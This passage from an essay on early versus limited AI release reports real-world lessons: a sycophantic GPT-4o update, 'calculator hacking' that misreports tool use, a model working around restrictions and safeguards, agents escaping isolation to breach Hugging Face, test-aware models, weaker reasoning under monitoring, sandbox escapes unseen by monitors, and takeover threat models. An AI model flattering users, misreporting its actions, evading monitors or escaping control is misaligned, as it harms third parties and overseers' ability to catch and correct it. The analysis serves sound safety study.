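Adaptation is harder to judge in employment because researchers do not yet agree on how much harm AI has done. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, 2026). The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it detected no fall in total employment (*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, 2026). Statistics Canada found that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according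 to Head Topics (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026).

These results are compatible with AI making it harder to get a first job while older workers keep theirs, but also, at least in Canada, with a weak job market for young workers in general. The studies don't show whether a government that wanted to help should retrain people for different occupations or encourage companies to hire beginners of every kind.

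Employers have been slow to take up AI. A quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting that AI had any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) described AI as still negligible in everyday life.

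Slow uptake gives workers and governments more time to respond, but it also means that after four years of public access, most American businesses have gained little experience that would help them with stronger models.

### Public information

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it warned that the chatbot could give plausible but wrong answers. Almost four years later, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots questions about how to vote in the American midterm elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 14% of the chatbots' answers in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

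Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface for programmers. The nonprofit said it got similar results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. By then, 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

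Most preparation for AI in elections had concerned deliberate deception. In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues considered the use of fake recordings and invented news to deceive voters. They suggested tools to detect AI-generated content, records of where a picture came from, and campaigns to make voters more skeptical. None of these would help someone who asks an ordinary chatbot where to vote and gets last year's address.

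Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, think such surprises are typical. When they wrote, the AI manipulation of elections that many people had thought imminent had not happened, while AI companions and chatbots that flatter users into delusions had surprised most observers. They also mention the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 predictions for 2026 were remarkably accurate about the technology but generally wrong about its social effects.

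These examples support part of the case for early release. When experts can't predict how people will use a technology, sometimes the only way to find out is to let people use it, as in the first row of the table above. But finding a fault doesn't always lead to a fix. In the voting test, the companies had known about the fault since 2022 and still had not fixed it.

### What would have happened anyway

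ChatGPT clearly made politicians pay attention to AI, but some work on regulation had already begun. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. National governments were drafting provisions on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT launched, and the European Parliament wrote much more detailed ones the year after the launch. The launch plausibly made the final rules stricter and sped up their adoption. China, by contrast, at first kept its rules flexible to help its companies catch up.

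GPT-4 came out fifteen weeks after ChatGPT and would probably have caused alarm by itself. If so, launching ChatGPT first gave European legislators little extra time in a process that took about 190 weeks.

Several of the most alarming events of 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in and the discoveries about cryptography, did not involve products on general sale. Officials can evidently take a model seriously before it goes on sale. Years of using chatbots may have made warnings about such models easier to believe, though nobody has measured this.

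Early release probably had its clearest effect on habits. Many users have learned from experience that AI can be wrong, which they could not have learned from a law or a laboratory report. But people who depend on a chatbot every day may be less willing to give it up if a regulator decides it is dangerous.

### Is diffusion slow enough to manage?

*AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in April 2025, makes the most developed argument that society has time to adapt. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. It separates the invention of new AI methods from the development of useful products and from people's decisions to adopt them. Users then have to learn new ways of working, and organizations and laws may have to change. Each stage can only go so fast, and a more capable model does little to speed up the later ones.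 Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the drawbacks of the delay are well known.

On this view, critics worry too much about how fast developers train and release models, because harm comes when people use AI, which gives governments and organizations many chances to step in. Narayanan and Kapoor cite ChatGPT's "thinking" models as an example of slow adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

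They admit that early release has removed one kind of protection, slow adoption. People who got the internet in the 1990s often tried it first at work or at a friend's house, then waited for computers to become cheaper, and learned gradually as more websites appeared. A new AI ability can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day a company launches it, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it.

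The 2026 figures on business use fit their account of the economy quite well. Security is different, as they acknowledge, because an attacker can use a new model without retraining a workforce or waiting for approval. Slow diffusion leaves a hospital exposed for longer, because it may take years to adopt the AI tools that would protect it, while criminals can adopt theirs in an afternoon.

Their confidence also depends on what AI becomes. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says the framework holds unless a future discontinuity occurs, for instance because AI learns to improve itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will diffuse slowly. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) expects ordinary policy to work if AI resembles earlier technologies, but doubts that typical regulation could do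 much if superintelligence spreads at a speed humanity has never seen.

Even people who think society has time to adapt do not think it has used that time well. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the US government's record on resilience as "underwhelming". *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

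### Adaptation buffers and the shrinking interval

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, proposed a way to measure how much time society has to adapt to a particular danger. She observed that the first model with a given ability may need a world-class computing cluster, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly, and a couple of years later the same ability may run on a gaming computer. She calls the time between those points an adaptation buffer, during which people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

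Toner suggests two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can keep a new ability private for a while and delay openly available versions, or researchers can forecast dangerous abilities sooner. Governments could use the time to help power grid operators improve their security, stockpile protective equipment, or screen orders for synthetic DNA. She wants large, urgent projects, and warns that if AI advances very fast, the buffers may be too short or several dangers may arrive together.

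Her proposal fits limited release better than early release. The buffer starts when developers know about an ability and ends when criminals can get that ability, so releasing a product that anyone can misuse shortens the buffer. Public use lengthens it only when it reveals an ability that private testing would have missed.

Buffers also seem to be getting shorter. In 2025, Toner described a lag of months or years between the best private models and openly available equivalents. Kapoor and Narayanan now put the gap between frontier and publicly available abilities at a few months at most. For comparison, the US government issued its June order on early access about two months after Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos Preview, and the EU took a year to go from imposing legal duties to enforcing them.

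AI also now progresses faster during each year of preparation. If a law took one year to write and enforce, the length of task AI can complete would double more than three times in that year, at METR's latest doubling time of about 110 days. If the law took as long as Europe's rules, the length would double about twelve times, assuming that pace held, compared with about six times at the historical rate.

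Supporters can answer that short intervals between releases are a good sign because each step is smaller. That would be true if companies were only dividing the same total progress into more steps, but total progress has sped up. Each release also creates work of its own. An election official who checked ChatGPT's answers in September 2026, when it ran on GPT-6 Astra, would have had to check them again after GPT-6.2 Astra replaced that model in November.

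How much this matters depends on the defense. Installing software updates promptly protects against many generations of hacking tools, and broad legal duties can cover models that legislators had not imagined, but a filter trained to recognize one model's fake pictures may fail on the next model's. Governments with little time would do better to invest in durable defenses, most of which they could have started building without waiting for a product. Toner does not extend the hope that society can adapt to cases where AI escapes human control. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of tools, but none of living with machines more capable than themselves.

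## What real use has taught about alignment, and whether it required a product

Early release is also supposed to help developers align their models, because users run into faults that tests missed. This has happened several times, but it justifies selling a model only if the developer could not have found the same faults by giving the model to its own staff or a few hundred outside testers.

### Bing's chatbot

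Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to people on a waiting list on 7 February 2023, and within days it was insulting and threatening users. In a two-hour conversation, it also told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

Microsoft's tests had not prepared it for how its chatbot would behave in long chats. On 15 February it wrote that chats of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or lead it to respond in a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft had also not fully expected people to talk to a search engine for entertainment. Two days later it limited each chat to five questions and each user to 50 questions a day.

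Testers probably could have found such behavior before the launch, although Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose it would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Long conversations triggered the problem, and testers could have had those themselves. Someone had also complained on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022 about a rude chatbot called Sidney, apparently during an early trial. Sydney was Microsoft's code name for the Bing chatbot. So a small trial had probably already produced the warning, and the public launch added the embarrassment that made Microsoft act within ten days.

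The limit on questions kept users away from the conditions in which the model misbehaved, without changing the model itself. That is a sensible emergency measure, but nobody learns from it how to train a better model.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version agreed with users and praised them far too readily. OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

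OpenAI explained the cause a few days later. It had made several changes to training at once. One of them rewarded the model for answers that ChatGPT users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people tend to approve of agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, OpenAI's results on automated tests were good, though none of the tests measured flattery. In a trial with a small share of users, people liked the new version. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it based on the test scores and the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

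A handful of experts came closest to catching the fault before launch. Ordinary users had helped cause it with their ratings and then helped hide it in the trial. Wide release made the problem obvious because thousands of people could compare absurd replies. OpenAI then added tests for flattery, promised to give testers' impressions more weight, and said it would block a launch over bad behavior even if the metrics were good. It could have taken all of these steps without releasing the update to the general public.

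OpenAI probably needed a mass audience to realize how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. This use made flattery more dangerous than it would be in a coding tool.

### Tests built from real conversations

A popular product also gives its developer a record of what people ask, and OpenAI has built tests from this record for several years. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.4, some of them consist of conversations that earlier models handled badly. Such tests are deliberately hard, so they do not show how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use.

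Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a newer method that OpenAI uses to estimate this:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior and to count the known kinds.
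4. After release, make the same counts on real conversations and compare them with the forecast.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, from forbidden sexual content to lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their forecasts before looking at the results.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports how well the method predicted changes in the frequency of different kinds of misbehavior. Where the frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 and a comparison was possible, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for deliberately hard tests. The median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5.

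The simulation did less well against a simple baseline, the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The simulation was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9, where a built-in bias in the simulation mattered more. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They calculated that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

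Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, and the simulation would have revealed it before the model was released. One success with a fairly common fault is limited evidence, but it suggests that developers can use conversations from one release to find some of the problems that supporters of early release expect the next one to reveal.

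Someone still has to supply the conversations. Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private records with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Researchers gathered it in 2023 and 2024 by offering free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their chats published. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Using the old chats, Williams and colleagues could still predict which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A research project with volunteers can therefore learn part of what a company learns from its customers.

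To see how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent, OpenAI replayed about 120,000 sessions by its own employees rather than customers. Because an unreleased agent might do real damage, another model simulated the results of its actions. With enough background material, the simulated sessions became so realistic that a model could pick out the real one no better than chance.

### A model that only employees used

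In July 2026, OpenAI described a long-running model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, before it caused trouble. When the model reached a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

In one case, staff had told the model to share its results only in an internal chat channel. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for posting results on a public website, and the model also did that, despite restrictions meant to prevent it. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself, and kept trying after a safeguard blocked the first attempt.

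OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behavior because they were designed for shorter tasks. Its approval system also reviewed one action at a time, so a series of acceptable actions could lead to something nobody would have approved. After suspending access, OpenAI built tests from the incidents and trained the model to keep track of earlier instructions during long sessions. A new monitor could pause a session and alert the user.

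To check the changes, OpenAI recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since it restored access. That is a short period, and OpenAI was evaluating its own fixes, but this is a more complete example of finding a fault, fixing it and checking the fix than Bing or GPT-4o.

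The benchmark incident arose in an internal evaluation, not even in employees' ordinary work. If this counts as iterative deployment, as OpenAI holds, a company could practice it for years without selling anything.

Limited use also had effects outside the company. Others working on the benchmark saw the model's result before OpenAI took it down, and built on it in their own entries. No harm came of it, but a more dangerous disclosure would have been just as hard to reverse.

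### Two incidents that began as tests

To measure its agents' hacking abilities fully, OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

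The tests did reveal the fault in this case, but only by letting it affect a third party. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cites the incident as one reason for better security in the company's research environments and closer monitoring of models' written reasoning.

Britain's AISI had a similar incident, also in July. It asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left the internet connection on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI has since stopped leaving the connection on by default.

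Both incidents show that a developer can learn alarming things about a model without a public launch. They also show that an unreleased model can still reach the public, so limited release is the cautious option only if testing environments are secure. The incidents don't show what paying customers would have encountered, because products run with safeguards that were removed for these evaluations.

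### Which lessons need a crowd

If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of a model's replies, testers need about 3 ÷ *p* replies to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The table applies this to a group of 1,000 testers who each send 20 messages a day.

| How often the fault appears | Replies needed | Time for 1,000 testers |
|---|---|---|
| 35 in 100,000 (calculator hacking in GPT-5.4) | about 8,500 | half a day |
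| 1 in 200,000 (about the rarest that OpenAI's simulation can measure) | 600,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | four years |

A modest group of testers can therefore find fairly common faults quickly, but finding the rarest ones takes something like a mass-market product. The numbers in this calculation matter less than its assumptions that testers use the model as the public does and that somebody recognizes the fault when it appears.

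Emotional dependence would probably be hard to study without a widely used product, because it develops over weeks and a developer's employees are a poor substitute for lonely users. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. A group of 1,000 users would include only one or two such people even if it were typical, which is too few to study.

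It is harder to say whether learning about flattery required a product. Expert testers sensed it in GPT-4o, and a developer that knows to look for it can write a test. But how much harm it does depends on the user and what they say, so a developer can learn this only from a wide range of users. OpenAI also searches past conversations for signs that a user's mood got worse, and found these conversations about twice as likely as others to contain lapses by the model. This method needs a great many conversations, and it would probably miss flattery, because flattery improves the user's mood.

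Testers can try only the kinds of misuse they think of, and criminals will think of others. But by the time a developer learns from actual crimes, people have already been harmed. That may be tolerable for spam, but nobody should want to find out this way whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

Even these lessons do not always require a full commercial launch. Developers can recruit volunteers, as WildChat did, or test an update for longer on a small share of existing users and ask them about more than whether they liked it. They can also let many people use a weaker model while they study a stronger one in private.

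A small, monitored group of users is enough to reveal many of the faults that worry alignment researchers most. An agent that works for days takes thousands of actions in one session, so a few hundred sessions offer many chances for it to exceed its instructions. Employees also give it harder work and more access than most customers would, and they can inspect its actions afterwards. Internal use revealed the long-running model's persistence. The faults discussed here that came closest to a loss of human control all appeared in internal use or in tests.

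### When a model suspects a test

Supporters of release have a newer argument for learning from use, which is that models recognize tests more often as they improve. This is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use.

According to 凤凰网, AISI reported in December 2026 that in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this without believing it or acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a more telling figure from Anthropic's own investigation, which used tools that examine the model's internal workings. Anthropic linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains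 that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, it is hard to know how far to discount the results.

Outside evaluators have the same difficulty. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that METR, in a review of an earlier Claude model, named evaluation awareness as its main concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment. The post also describes a Meta model that named METR and another evaluator, Apollo Research, in its reasoning and called the scenarios classic traps.

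Real use looks much less like a test to a model than traditional evaluations do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify many transcripts, it labeled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of simulated conversations built from real ones and 99–100% of transcripts from six sets of traditional tests. The simulation therefore keeps most of real use's advantage in not looking like a test. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* recommends that developers make tests more like deployment, which fits this result.

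Evaluation awareness also weakens the evidence from a passed test more than the evidence from a failed one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, that safe models pass a test 95% of the time and that unsafe ones pass 20% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that the model is unsafe to 5%, and a failure raises it to 80%. Now suppose that unsafe models recognize the test half the time, and then pass as often as safe ones do. The chance that the model is unsafe is now 13% after a pass, up from 5%, and 68% after a failure, down from 80%.

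The AISI incident is a warning against excusing a model's failure in a test on the grounds that the model thought nothing in the test was real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the test a simulation.

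All this makes real use more valuable, but employees' daily work is real use too. The best argument for releasing a model beyond employees is that close monitoring may give it clues that it is being watched. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told that a program was monitoring them, 凤凰网 reported. Ordinary public use might give fewer such clues, although developers monitor their products too.

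A developer learns nothing from a model's use if nobody notices what the model did, and noticing is getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties monitors depend on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, write that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In the least protected of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in at most about 16% of all runs. The monitor had access only to the model's actions, not its reasoning, and it caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

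### Failures that stay hidden

In "Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails" (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth accepted that trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it works in most fields. He argued that if it also works for AI, people will probably survive because they will notice the problems and fix them. He concluded that the worlds where AI kills everyone are mostly ones where this process fails, so research to reduce the danger should focus on those worlds.

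Wentworth described several ways it could break down. AI might improve so fast that nobody gets a second attempt. A model might behave well until it is strong enough that it no longer has to. Or people might fail to notice a problem because they do not know what to look for. He thought RLHF made this last failure more likely, because training a model towards answers that look good to people removes only the faults they can see.

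The GPT-4o update is a small example of what he meant. Users gave high ratings to flattery they did not recognize as a fault, and the update then passed a trial based on users' approval. The ordinary process also worked in this case, since OpenAI began withdrawing the update within three days. But extreme flattery is easy to recognize, and a model that gave slightly worse advice on subjects its users could not judge might go on doing so for years.

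Wentworth's argument concerns where extra research would do the most good, and does not show that learning from use is worthless. His two kinds of world are also not entirely separate. Whether a developer gets a second attempt depends partly on how fast it moves and how closely it watches its models, so a cautious developer might turn a world where iteration fails into one where it works.

### Failures that cannot be undone

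People often say that alignment is frightening because humanity has to get it right on the first critical try. In "On 'first critical tries' in AI alignment" (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tied the phrase to the first time that AIs are in a position to disempower humanity if they try. People could not learn from a failure at that point, because they could no longer correct anything.

Carlsmith distinguished several versions of this situation. A single AI might be able to take over without help, a group might be able to if they coordinated, or many AIs might seek power at around the same time without coordinating and together leave people with none. He thought people could plausibly avoid the first version altogether and should try to. The others are harder to avoid if very capable AIs are working throughout the economy.

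He added that people can learn a great deal before any critical try, from experiments and lesser failures. But that evidence comes from AIs that had no chance of taking over, so people can't learn much from it about how an AI would behave if it had the chance.

Releasing a product to a billion users can reveal many lesser failures, but it can't show what a model would do with an opportunity that no current model has. Wide use can also bring the dangerous situation closer, because the more systems AIs run, the more power they would have if many of them misbehaved together. Releasing to a small monitored group avoids most of that added risk, but it still can't show how a model would act on such an opportunity.

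### Do weaker models show early forms of the same failures?

The usual reply is that milder forms of dangerous failures will appear first. Models that try clumsily to deceive their developers will probably come before any that can do it skillfully, and researchers can study the clumsy ones. Christiano and Amodei both rely on something like this when they expect the most useful safety work to come from models that are close to being dangerous. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, make the same case for studying how models reason about the people and programs checking them. They write that current models "still give us a chance to study it directly", before the behavior matters more.

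Decent evidence suggests that alignment problems appear in early forms before they become serious. OpenAI's long-running model worked around restrictions to finish its tasks, and agents in the Hugging Face incident did so on a much larger scale. Evaluation awareness was a curiosity before it became a serious obstacle to testing. The AISI investigation found results similar to Mythos 5's in models from other developers, so a lesson from one model may apply to many of its contemporaries.

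But seeing an early form of a problem does not guarantee that a company will prevent the later one. By the time OpenAI published its report on 20 July, it had found the persistent model's faults, repaired its safeguards and restored access. The Hugging Face incident happened the same month. The repairs covered employees' use of a model, but the break-in came from an evaluation with reduced safeguards, so what OpenAI learned in one part of its work did not protect another. Calculator hacking was also a known fault when OpenAI released GPT-5.4, but the model still did it, about 21 times as often as forecast.

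Researchers can also draw the wrong lesson from an early form of a problem. If they train a model until they stop catching it in clumsy deception, it may have stopped deceiving them, or it may only have become better at hiding it. They would need better tools for examining the model's internal workings to tell which had happened.

Developers already rely on lessons carrying over from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the newer ones. It also lists as limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that evaluation awareness might be more common than Anthropic believes.

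Developers can measure how well lessons carry over to the next model, at least for common faults. Before each release, a company could publish a forecast of how often the new model will repeat the last one's faults, then publish the actual rates, much as Williams and colleagues did with GPT-5.4. A run of accurate forecasts would be evidence that experience with one model prepares a developer for the next. The forecasts would cover only faults that happen often enough to count and that a monitor can recognize, which excludes the failures that most worry Wentworth and Carlsmith.
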